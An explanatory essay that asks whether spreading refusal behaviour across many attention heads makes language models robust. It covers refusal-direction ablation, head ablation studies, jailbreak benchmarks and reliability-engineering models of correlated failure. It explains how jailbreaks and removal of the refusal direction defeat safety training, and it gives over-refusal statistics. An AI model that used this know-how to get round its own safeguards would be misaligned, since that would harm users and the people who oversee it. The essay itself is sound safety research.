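# Does spreading safety behaviour across many attention heads give a language model real redundancy?

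## What are attention heads, refusal and jailbreaks, and what is being claimed?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers who release one as a chat assistant usually train it to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a violent crime. Users can often get round the refusal with a suitably worded prompt, called a jailbreak, and some researchers look for the reason inside the network. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that refusal in four open-weight chat models (models whose weights anyone can download) depended heavily on a small share of the components called attention heads. They then trained the models to spread refusal over many heads, and reported that it held up better when they removed heads and when they tried jailbreaks.

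In engineering, redundancy means having more parts than a function needs, so that the function survives if some of them fail. Whether many heads that contribute to refusal provide redundancy depends on what makes heads fail, which depends on what a head does.

### Inside a transformer layer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, hundreds long in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which carry information from one token's vector to another's, and a feed-forward block, which works on each vector separately. Both add their output to the vector rather than overwriting it, so by the last layer a token's vector is the original plus everything the heads and feed-forward blocks have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues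 (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe the parts of a layer as "reading" from it and "writing" to it.

Take one head h and the token at position i. The head first computes attention weights: it compares the vector at i with the vector at every position up to and including i, and turns the comparisons into positive numbers A_ij that add up to 1. It then multiplies each of those vectors by a learned matrix W_V, averages the results using the weights, and multiplies the average by a second learned matrix W_O. That gives the head's output at position i:

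O_h = W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V x_j

A head with weight 0.9 on one earlier word therefore adds, more or less, a transformed copy of that word's vector. All the heads of a layer do this in parallel, and the layer's attention output is their sum:

Attn = O_1 + O_2 + … + O_H

Elhage and colleagues show that this sum equals the textbook formula, and they call the heads "independent and additive". "Independent" here means only that no head needs the output of another head in the same layer. The heads in a layer still all take the same vectors as input, and heads in later layers take vectors that earlier heads have changed. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two open-weight models from Meta that recur throughout this research, each have 1,024 heads, with 32 in each of 32 layers.

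### Refusals, jailbreaks and how researchers count them

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes refusal training as fine-tuning on harmful queries paired with refusals. This makes stock phrases such as "I cannot" more likely after a harmful request. OpenAI has moved away from this yes-or-no scheme. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-5's training multiplied a score for an answer's safety by a score for its helpfulness, so a partial answer within the rules can score higher than a flat refusal. Studies of refusal heads mostly use Llama and Qwen chat models from 2023 and 2024, and their findings concern yes-or-no refusal.

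A jailbreak is an input written so that a model answers a request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in role-play, some translate it into a language with little training data, and some attach a string of characters found by automated search. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight systems on 264 requests, first worded plainly and then reworked with eleven known techniques. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% on average. They rose by about 21 percentage points in the three smaller systems, which have up to 31 billion parameters, but fell in three of the larger ones. The size effect is tentative with so few systems, but it is relevant here because the models in the attention-head studies are mostly at the small end.

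The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Huang and colleagues call it the harmfulness rate and judge each answer with Llama-Guard-3-8B, a Meta model built to classify unsafe text. The choice of judge can greatly change the measured rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested translation attacks on three models and got a success rate of 96.0% when they counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. When a second language model graded the answers for specific and convincing content, the rate was 2.7%. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

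Measured success also depends on the number of attempts. An attack with a 1% chance per try succeeds at least once in 90 independent tries about 60% of the time. For reasons like this, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns against ranking attacks or models by rates from different studies. Huang and colleagues report a before-and-after comparison with one judge and one set of attacks, which is more reliable, though any blind spot in the judge affects both measurements.

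Over-refusal is the opposite error, refusing harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a question about how to kill a Python process, which to a programmer means stopping a program. Xue and colleagues trace the problem to the training examples, from which a model learns to refuse in response to cues in harmful queries, even though some of those cues are harmless in themselves.

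Any claim about robustness needs an over-refusal rate beside it, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates in 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032), so neither can substitute for the other. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of toxic prompts and refused 11.12% of harmless ones on the *OR-Bench* (2024) benchmark. On a harder subset of the same benchmark, Huang and colleagues recorded an over-refusal rate of 62.62% for the same model, before any retraining. Over-refusal rates, like attack success rates, therefore can't be carried over from one study to another.

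### The refusal direction

Much of the work on refusal heads relies on a measuring device from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model and recorded the residual stream just after the end of each instruction, where the model is about to start its reply. Call the average vector for the harmful instructions μ and the average for the harmless ones ν. The refusal direction is the difference:

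r = μ − ν

Each layer gives a candidate for r at each token position in that stretch. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on further instructions and kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little other change in behaviour.

To remove the direction, they scaled r to length 1 (written r̂) and subtracted from each vector x whatever part of it lay along r̂:

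x′ = x − r̂ r̂ᵀx

The term r̂ᵀx is a single number, the amount of x that points along the refusal direction. Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and that harmful requests averaged (5, 6) and harmless ones (2, 2). The difference between these averages is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request at x = (4, 7) has r̂ᵀx = 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8, and removing the direction moves it to (4, 7) − 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, 0.6). A harmless request at (1, 3) has r̂ᵀx = 3, and removing the direction moves it to (1, 3) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, 0.6). Both requests end at the same point, so nothing later in the network could distinguish them. In a real model they would still differ along thousands of other directions, which the projection does not change.

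Arditi and colleagues applied the projection at every layer and token position, and the chat models they tested then answered many harmful requests they had previously refused. Describing refusal as a single direction is still a simplification, because *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for eleven sets of refusals and found them geometrically distinct.

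The direction r̂ is useful for studying heads because a layer's attention output is the sum of its heads' outputs. The layer's attention therefore adds r̂ᵀO_1 + r̂ᵀO_2 + … + r̂ᵀO_H along r̂, and each term measures how much one head pushes towards refusal.

### What it means to remove a head

A large number does not prove that the model needs the head. Researchers test that with ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component and seeing what changes. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so anyone ablating a head has to put something in place of O_h.

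The simplest replacement for a head's output is a vector of zeros, which Huang and colleagues use to mask the highest-scoring heads. Mean ablation instead uses the head's average output over many inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zeroing removes both the head's average contribution and its variation from input to input, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The rest of the network was trained with that average present, so zeroing can do damage that has little to do with the information the head carried. A third option, resampling, substitutes the head's output on some other input.

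Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tried to measure that extra damage. They distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the input, from spoofing, in which the replacement value gives later parts of the network wrong information. To keep spoofing small, they searched for the constant replacement value that hurt the model least. They tested this on a simple sentence-completion task in GPT-2-small, an early language model. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from zeroing a typical component therefore came from the zeros themselves, not from the loss of information. The percentages may not carry over to refusal in larger models, since the task had nothing to do with refusal and GPT-2-small is tiny by current standards, but there is no obvious reason why zeroing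 refusal heads would avoid this problem.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, used a different operation called undifferentiated attention. They shrink one of the matrices that produce the attention weights until the weights are flat. At the tenth token, for example, each of the ten tokens so far gets a weight of one tenth. A flattened head still adds a vector to the residual stream, but it can no longer give more weight to the words that matter. Zhou and colleagues also tried scaling a head's output down to almost nothing, which is close to zeroing it. Flattening raised the attack success rate more than scaling did in both models they tested. They conclude that safety heads work mainly by extracting features from the input. Spoofing is another possible explanation, because a flattened head still passes an uninformative average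 to later layers and a zeroed head does not.

Some interventions called ablation do more than remove a head's contribution. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, subtract from a head's output a vector that points towards refusal. This can make the head counteract refusal, whereas zeroing only removes its output, so the number of heads needed to break a model should not be compared across the two methods.

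The choice of replacement also matters more as more parts are removed. In one test of ordinary predictions in *Through the Looking Glass*, replacing the few components that a prediction needed gave results within seven points of each other, whether the replacements were zeros, means or resampled values. When everything except those components was replaced, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled values. Tests of redundancy remove dozens of heads, which puts them between these two extremes.

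### The claim, and the reason to doubt it

Huang and colleagues reason that if many heads encode refusal redundantly, "disabling or bypassing any small group of heads" will no longer defeat it. They try to create this redundancy by switching off random heads during training.

In a toy version of the example above, ten heads together add 8 along the refusal direction for a harmful request, and the model refuses whenever the total is above 5. (Real models have no such clean threshold, and feed-forward blocks also contribute.) If two heads supply 3 each and the other eight supply 0.25 each, removing the two leaves 2, so the model answers. If all ten supply 0.8 each, removing any two leaves 6.4, so the model still refuses.

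A jailbreak bypasses heads without disabling them, so the argument needs a further premise, that a jailbreak can bypass only a limited number of heads. The layer equations don't support this premise. Someone who types a prompt can't choose which heads to remove, but doesn't need to, because every head in a layer computes its output from the same set of vectors, and those vectors come from the prompt. In the toy model, a wording that lowers each head's contribution from 0.8 to 0.4 reduces the total from 8 to 4, and the model answers with all ten heads intact.

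There is some evidence that real jailbreaks have effects of this kind. In Llama-3-8B, Yin and colleagues identified 21 heads that contributed less to refusal under successful attacks, and traced the drop to the tokens of the attack template, the wording an attacker puts around the request. Another 17 heads became more active under the same attacks, so one prompt does not affect every head in the same way. But the prompt reaches all of them, and if one piece of wording can weaken twenty heads at once, a model with refusal spread over two hundred may be no harder to jailbreak.

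## When do redundant parts fail together?

Engineers who design nuclear plants and aircraft have dealt for decades with redundant parts that fail from a shared cause. Most of the ideas needed to judge redundancy among attention heads come from their work on pumps, guidance units and flight software.

### The product rule

Suppose a power plant has n pumps in parallel, any one of which can supply all the cooling water it needs. Each pump fails to start with probability p. If the failures are independent, the probability that every pump fails is

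P(all fail) = p × p × … × p = p^n

With p = 0.1, three pumps all fail one time in a thousand, and six all fail one time in a million. Each extra pump cuts the risk tenfold, so by this formula a plant could reach almost any level of reliability by buying enough mediocre pumps.

Failures A and B are independent when P(B | A), the probability of B given that A has happened, equals P(B). When two pumps fail independently, knowing that the first has failed gives no information about the second. Whether or not the failures are independent, the probability that both happen is P(A) × P(B | A). If the first pump stopped because the pump room flooded, P(B | A) is close to 1 and the second pump adds almost no protection.

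In lectures on nuclear risk assessment, Zio (2025) distinguishes two ways that parts can stop failing independently. In a common-cause failure, one shared cause directly disables several parts, as in the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant. In a cascading failure, the loss of one part puts extra load on the rest, as in the 2003 blackout that spread across northeastern North America. Engineers can look for cascades by diagramming how parts depend on one another. A common cause may not appear in that diagram, since a flood can disable all the pumps in a room even if they aren't connected.

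### The beta-factor model

In the 1970s the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed the beta-factor model, a simple correction to the product rule. He attributed a fraction β of each part's failures to shared events that disable every part at once, and the remaining 1 − β to events that disable one part alone.

A shared event therefore happens with probability βp and takes out everything. When there is no shared event, each part still fails on its own with probability (1 − β)p, and these separate failures obey the product rule. Adding the two routes to total failure gives

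P(all fail) = βp + (1 − βp) × [(1 − β)p]^n

With p = 0.1, n = 3 and β = 0.1, the shared event contributes 0.01, and the separate failures contribute 0.99 × 0.09³, or about 0.0007. The total is about 0.0107, more than ten times the product rule's 0.001. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of parts and for a smaller β.

| Number of parts | Product rule | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
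| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0180 | 0.0140 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 | 0.0059 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.0051 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |

The term βp doesn't depend on n, so with β = 0.1, adding pumps can't bring the risk below 0.01. Going from three pumps to ten lowers the risk by less than 0.001, while halving β with three pumps lowers it by nearly 0.005. Once a system has a few parts, an engineer usually reduces the risk more by removing a shared cause of failure, such as by moving one pump to another room, than by adding another pump.

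### Common causes in nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, has collected evidence on how often parts fail together. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) recounts the history of this work. In 1998 the NRC published guidelines, NUREG/CR-5485, for representing common-cause failures in a plant's risk assessment. The estimates come from a database of failure reports, in which analysts code how badly the components had degraded, how close together the failures came and how strong the case is for a shared cause. Two analysts review every event, but the coding still depends on engineering judgement, so the estimates are less precise than their decimal places suggest.

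The guidelines describe a more detailed model than Fleming's, in which a shared cause can disable some parts and spare others. For a group of m redundant parts, let n_k be the number of failure events in which exactly k of them failed from the same cause. The alpha factor for k is that number as a share of all failure events:

α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m)

In a hypothetical record of 100 failure events among sets of three pumps, 95 events involve one pump, 3 involve two and 2 involve all three. Then α_1 = 0.95, α_2 = 0.03 and α_3 = 0.02.

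Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, estimate from real plants that when motor-driven pumps fail to start, exactly two fail together in about 1% of events (α_2 = 0.0107). The share is about 3.5% (0.0347) among failures with an environmental cause, such as fire, debris or extreme temperature.

Before adding data on a particular component, analysts start with a general estimate of how likely parts are to fail together. Across all kinds of equipment, these estimates are two to three times higher for environmental causes than for failures in general, 40–80% higher for design, manufacturing and installation errors, and about 50% lower for causes inside a component, such as wear. Heat, dirt or a design error can affect several parts more easily than a fault that begins inside one of them.

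The starting estimates also vary by equipment type. They are two to three times higher for strainers, which filter debris out of water, than for equipment in general, and 40–70% lower for pumps and generators. A plausible reason for the strainers' higher estimates is that all the strainers in a system filter the same water, so debris that clogs one will probably reach the others.

US plants had 164 common-cause events in the five years to 2001, but only 13 in the four years to 2020. The whole redundant group failed in only 69 of the 405 events over the full period, so Fleming's all-or-nothing assumption is pessimistic for this kind of equipment. Judging by the pump figures, β also appears to be well below the 0.1 used in the worked example, though it can be far higher with identical software.

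### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 exploded on its first flight on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. It carried two inertial reference systems, computers that calculate a rocket's position and motion from gyroscopes and accelerometers. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two units had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup.

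About 37 seconds after main engine ignition, the software in the active unit tried to convert a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The value was too large, and the unit shut down. The flight computer couldn't switch to the backup because the backup had already shut down for the same reason, one 72-millisecond cycle earlier. According to the European Space Agency's press release *Ariane 501* (1996), the engine nozzles then swung to their extreme position, the rocket veered abruptly, and the links between the boosters and the core stage ruptured, which triggered self-destruction.

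The guidance units came from Ariane 4, an earlier rocket whose flight path had never produced so large a value. Furniss reported in *Flight International* that they flew without being tested for the new launch conditions. The board also criticised the Ariane programme's habit of preparing only for random hardware failures. If those are the only concern, a unit that detects an error should shut down, because the other unit is almost certainly healthy. But two copies of a program that receive the same input make the same error. For faults like this one, β is 1 and the second unit adds no protection.

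### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The obvious response is to replace the copies with different versions. In N-version programming, an idea from 1978, separate teams write N programs from one specification, and a voter takes the majority output. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have begun to experiment with many versions again, now that language models have made programs cheap to write.

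The idea of redundancy comes from hardware, where it has worked well. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the analogy to software is uncertain. Physical parts wear out largely independently of one another, whereas software fails because of design faults, and two people can introduce the same fault.

Knight and Leveson (1986) directly tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson generated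 a different set for each program so that a shared set wouldn't filter out the faults the programs had in common.

This produced 27 programs, nine from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine. Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million further random cases. They compared each program's 241 computed values with the output of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests, and counted any discrepancy as a failure.

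Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed. If their failures had been independent, we would expect two or more programs to fail together on about 127 of the million cases, given their individual failure rates. This happened on 1,255 cases, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. We would expect three or more to fail together on less than one case, but this happened on 704. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

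Failures coincided across the two universities as well, so any teachers and habits that students at one university shared can't be the whole explanation. One Virginia program and one Irvine program both failed on 325 of the same cases, when we would expect about two if their failures were independent.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same case only eight times. Other programmers, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 occurred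 on cases where the first program also failed. A shared mistake can lead to many joint failures or very few, depending on the rest of the program. Knight and Leveson based their test of independence only on the failures, not on the faults that caused them.

Proponents of N-version programming criticised the study. The experiment had limits, most of which the original paper acknowledged. It covered a single problem, the programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. But Knight and Leveson noted that their most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with other people's. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they later accused their critics of making inaccurate statements about their work.

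Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence, but they did not claim that N-version programming never works, and their counts imply that voting would have helped. An average program failed on about 702 cases in a million. Suppose three of the 27 programs vote, and the vote is lost whenever at least two of them fail. Averaged over every possible trio, that happens on about 37 cases in a million, which is 19 times better than a single program. If failures were independent, it would happen on about one case in a million, more than 600 times better. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have overestimated the improvement more than thirtyfold.

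### Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explain how programs written in complete isolation can fail together. Their model draws n programs at random from all those that the available programmers might write for a given specification. For a particular input x, θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on x. They call the function θ the "intensity of coincident errors". The key idea, as Popov and Littlewood (2004) explain in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, is that inputs vary in difficulty.

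Fix one input x. Each program comes from a separate draw, so the probability that all n fail on x is θ(x)^n, exactly as in the product rule. In operation the input varies, and the overall probability is the average over all the inputs that the system meets:

P(all fail) = E[θ(X)^n]

The product rule would instead take the average failure rate first and then raise it to the power n, which gives (E[θ(X)])^n. For n of 2 or more, t^n is a curve that bends upwards, and for any such curve the average of the outputs is at least the output of the average (a result called Jensen's inequality). Hence

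E[θ(X)^n] ≥ (E[θ(X)])^n

The two sides are equal only if every input is equally difficult. With two programs, the gap is exactly the variance of the difficulty:

E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X))

Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.01, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.91. The average program fails on 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.1 of inputs, the same rate as the pumps. The product rule gives a probability of 0.001 that three programs all fail. The true probability is 0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.91³, or about 0.075, which is 75 times as high. The programs fail together because the hard inputs are hard for nearly every programmer, even though no programmer copied another and no program affected any other.

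Adding more programs helps slowly, and with ten, the chance that all of them fail is still about 3.9%. This is the system's failure rate only if one correct program is enough, but a voter can't tell which program is correct. A two-out-of-three vote on these inputs fails about 9.8% of the time, against 10% for a single program. Adding more voters raises the rate back towards 10%, because most of the programs are wrong on the hard inputs. Eckhardt and Lee therefore derived a condition for when several programs are better than one.

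Fleming's model is a special case of this one. If θ(x) is 1 on a fraction βp of inputs and (1 − β)p on the rest, the average of θ(x)^n is the beta-factor formula. Adding parts then cannot reduce the probability that they all fail below βp, the share of inputs on which every possible version fails.

Knight and Leveson's results are what we would expect if some inputs are harder than others. Their programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem they had found hardest. The theory assumes that inputs come from ordinary use, but someone who can choose the input, such as a person writing a jailbreak, can look for one where θ(x) is high.

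### Diversity

If parts fail together because the same inputs are hard for all of them, the remedy is to build parts that find different inputs hard. Engineers call this diversity. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions that come from different development methods. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that a program written by method A fails on x, and θ_B(x) the same for method B. One program of each kind fail together with probability

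P(both fail) = E[θ_A(X) θ_B(X)] = E[θ_A(X)] × E[θ_B(X)] + Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X))

The first term is the probability of joint failure given by the product rule, which assumes independence. The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for it. When it is negative, programs from two methods fail together less often on average than independent programs would. Two programs written by one method can't do this, because the covariance is then a variance, which is never negative.

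In the earlier example, two programs written by method A fail together with probability 0.083. Suppose method B has the same values of θ, but a different 10% of inputs are hard for it. Then 80% of inputs are easy for both methods, and the other 20% are hard for exactly one. The probability that a program from A and a program from B both fail is 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.91, or about 0.0019. If their failures were independent, it would be 0.01. This mixed pair is about 44 times less likely to fail together than two programs from method A, even though each program is as likely to fail as before.

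How much it helps to use different methods depends on whether they are likely to fail on different inputs, and methods that differ on paper may not be. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment by Kelly and Avizienis that used specifications in three different languages. One person had written all three, so Knight and Leveson considered the independence "syntactic only". They recommended that software engineers learn from hardware designers, who try to identify common failure modes and then change the design to remove them. This is a much stronger strategy than having programmers work separately and hoping that their mistakes differ.

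Even versions that start out diverse may become less so as engineers test and debug them. Popov and Littlewood describe this as a trade-off, because each version also becomes more reliable. In the extreme case where every team debugs on the same tests, the faults that survive are the ones those tests miss, and these may be the same faults in every version.

Some systems have used diversity to detect errors instead of outvoting them. In the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, two different programs ran on separate processors. The system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much, and the crew could still land using backup procedures. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signals around Gothenburg and switched the lights to red if the programs' outputs differed. This arrangement needs a safe state to fall back on, and it can't detect an error when both programs give the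 same wrong answer.

Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, observe that Eckhardt and Lee's model and Littlewood and Miller's both describe a randomly chosen pair of versions, while an engineer has one specific pair. This makes the models harder to apply to a real system. Among the 27 programs, two pairs from the same development process differed widely. The Virginia program that coincided 325 times with one Irvine program was far from independent of it. Another Virginia program and the least reliable Irvine program failed on the same cases 15 times, compared with about 11 expected by chance.

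Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that measuring how often a specific pair of programs fails together is impractical for systems that must almost never fail. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs. If they are independent, they fail together once in ten billion runs. If a shared weakness makes joint failure a thousand times more likely, they fail together once in ten million runs. A million tests would probably record no joint failure in either case. Butler and Finelli also reject taking independence as an axiom, because they consider the arguments for it too weak.

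## What kind of independence would many heads need?

If each pump in a plant can provide all the cooling needed, the plant loses its cooling only when every pump fails. Attention heads are less redundant than this because refusal depends on the total of what they add, so it can fail while some of the heads still work.

### Sharing a load

In a hypothetical model, a harmful request normally produces a refusal signal of 100. The signal is the sum of what the heads add along the refusal direction, and the model refuses if the signal is at least 40. The table compares a version with eight equal heads and one with 200.

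| | 8 heads | 200 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Normal contribution of each head | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| Removals that stop the model refusing | 5 | 121 |
| Heads that must reverse their contribution to stop it refusing | 3 | 61 |
| Signal left if an input cuts every contribution by 65% | 35 | 35 |

Someone who can switch off any 20 heads can defeat the first version, but the second would still have a signal of 90. Spreading the signal helps against anything that disables a fixed number of heads. It does almost nothing against anything that weakens a fixed share of them, because the share that must fail is nearly the same in both versions (62.5% of eight heads, 60.5% of 200). An input that cuts every head's contribution by more than 60% stops the model from refusing, however many heads share the signal.

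El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, proved a general version of the removal calculation. They treat neurons as physical parts that can break, and ask how many a network can lose before its output is too far off. For a network with one layer, the guaranteed number is the slack divided by the largest weight. The slack in our example is 100 − 40 = 60, and 60/12.5 = 4.8, so the model can lose any four of eight equal heads. With 200 equal heads, the guarantee is 60/0.5 = 120. The guarantee shrinks quickly if the heads are unequal, because it has to hold even when the most important ones are lost first. If the largest of the 200 contributed 20, the guarantee would fall to 60/20 = 3.

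El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also consider "Byzantine" neurons, which send arbitrary values instead of outputting nothing. If those values have no limit, a single Byzantine neuron can ruin the output of any network. Similarly, nothing prevents an attention head from writing against refusal. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads clear information from the residual stream by writing the negative of what earlier components wrote. In our example, a head that reverses its contribution lowers the refusal signal twice as much as one that outputs nothing. A head could also push against refusal more strongly than it normally pushes for it. If each of the 200 heads could push against refusal with a strength of 9.5, seven of them would bring the signal down to 30.

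Real models are more complicated. Feed-forward blocks also contribute, and there is no fixed threshold like 40 because the model rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it. Losing an early head may also weaken later ones or lead later components to compensate. These effects would change the numbers of heads in the table, but the heads would still share a common input, which is why the last row is the same for both versions.

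### Why correlation limits the gain

If heads failed independently, the case for spreading refusal across many of them would be very strong. If each head contributed nothing on 10% of requests, regardless of what the others did, the version with eight heads would lose five or more of them on about one request in 2,300. The version with 200 would lose 121 or more on fewer than one request in 10⁶⁶. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for models combined by majority vote. If the models fail independently, the probability that the majority is wrong falls exponentially as the number of models grows.

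But the heads all work on the same prompt, and some prompts are probably hard for many of them at once, just as some inputs were hard for most programmers in Eckhardt and Lee's model. A standard formula shows what this costs. Suppose each head's contribution varies from request to request with variance σ², and any two heads have correlation ρ. (A correlation of 0 means that knowing one contribution gives no help in predicting the other along a straight line, and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together.) The variance of the sum of n contributions consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

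Var(average) = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With σ = 1 and no correlation, going from 8 heads to 200 cuts the variance from 0.125 to 0.005. With ρ = 0.2, it falls only from 0.30 to 0.204, and no number of heads can bring it below 0.2 because the first term in the brackets doesn't depend on n. Similarly, the beta factor's contribution to the risk that every pump fails doesn't depend on the number of pumps.

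Suppose the standard deviation of each head's contribution is half its normal size, and the total refusal signal follows a bell curve around 100. With ρ = 0.2, the signal drops below 40 on about 1.4% of requests with 8 heads and 0.4% with 200. Adding more heads would barely lower that rate. With ρ = 0, the signal from 200 heads would practically never drop below 40.

Lowering the correlation often reduces the variance more than adding heads does. With eight heads and σ = 1, halving ρ to 0.1 reduces the variance to 0.2125, almost as low as with 200 heads at the original correlation. In a real model, some pairs of heads will be more correlated than others. If all the heads have equal variance, the average correlation over all pairs replaces ρ. Heads that become more active when others weaken would lower that average.

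### Three conditions

The removal calculation and the correlation formula describe different kinds of independence, and a jailbreak tests a third. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) complain that engineers have overused the word "independent". Early writers on software hoped that "independent" teams would produce "independent" versions that failed "independently", but only the last use has a formal definition. The table lists separately the conditions that matter for refusal heads.

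| Condition | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence under removal | Losing some heads does not stop the rest from producing a refusal | Ablate larger and larger sets of heads, starting with the biggest contributors, and record when refusals stop |
| Independence over inputs | Across ordinary inputs, the failure of one head does not make the failure of another more likely | Measure each head's contribution on many plainly worded harmful requests, and compare how often heads are weak together with how often chance predicts |
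| Independence under chosen inputs | No input that an adversary can find makes enough heads fail at once | Search for attacks on the finished model, and measure how much of the refusal signal the best one removes |

A model can meet one of the first two conditions without the other. If one of eight heads supplies 70 of the 100 units, the heads may vary independently across requests, but removing that head leaves only 30 units. Conversely, safety behaviour spread equally across 200 heads could survive the loss of any 120, but the heads could still weaken together on the same difficult requests.

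Heads can meet the first two conditions without meeting the third. Suppose 200 heads contribute equally to refusal on average, and their contributions vary independently except when a request contains one peculiar wording, which cuts every head's contribution by 65%. In ordinary use, that wording appears once in a billion requests. A researcher who removed 120 heads would find that the model still refused. One who measured correlations across a million ordinary requests would almost certainly miss the wording and find nothing wrong. But an attacker who discovered it could use it in every request.

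In symbols, let f(x) be 1 if the model fails to refuse harmful request x, and 0 if it refuses. If P(x) is how often x occurs, then

Failure rate in ordinary use = Σ P(x) f(x)

Failure rate against a perfect attacker = max f(x)

A rare input barely affects the sum but can determine the maximum by itself, so knowing the sum puts no useful limit on the maximum. Correlations across ordinary inputs have the same weakness because they are averages too.

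Littlewood and Strigini use the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which help turn website names into numerical addresses. Fires and hardware faults at different sites are close to independent, so having 13 servers protects well against them. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server has to do about 13 times the work. But if all the servers share a software defect that opens a back door, attacking all of them takes little more effort than attacking one. And if a corrupted server can subvert the rest, having 13 makes the system less secure, because breaking any one is enough. Removing heads one at a time is like guessing the passwords. A jailbreak that weakens all the heads is like the back door, and a head that can write strongly against refusal comes close to the corrupted server.

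Real attackers are not perfect, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability still applies to deliberate attacks because attackers don't fully know the system and its owner doesn't know what they will try. The third condition is therefore a matter of degree. A weakness that takes a year to find is much less serious than one that takes a minute, although the difference matters less after someone finds it, since intruders may then exploit it intensively until somebody fixes it.

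Neural networks have shown a similar gap between the first condition and the third. In *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018) distinguish internal faults, such as lost neurons, from faults that arrive through the input. They think modern networks may have some built-in tolerance of internal faults, but that this isn't enough to make them tolerate input faults.

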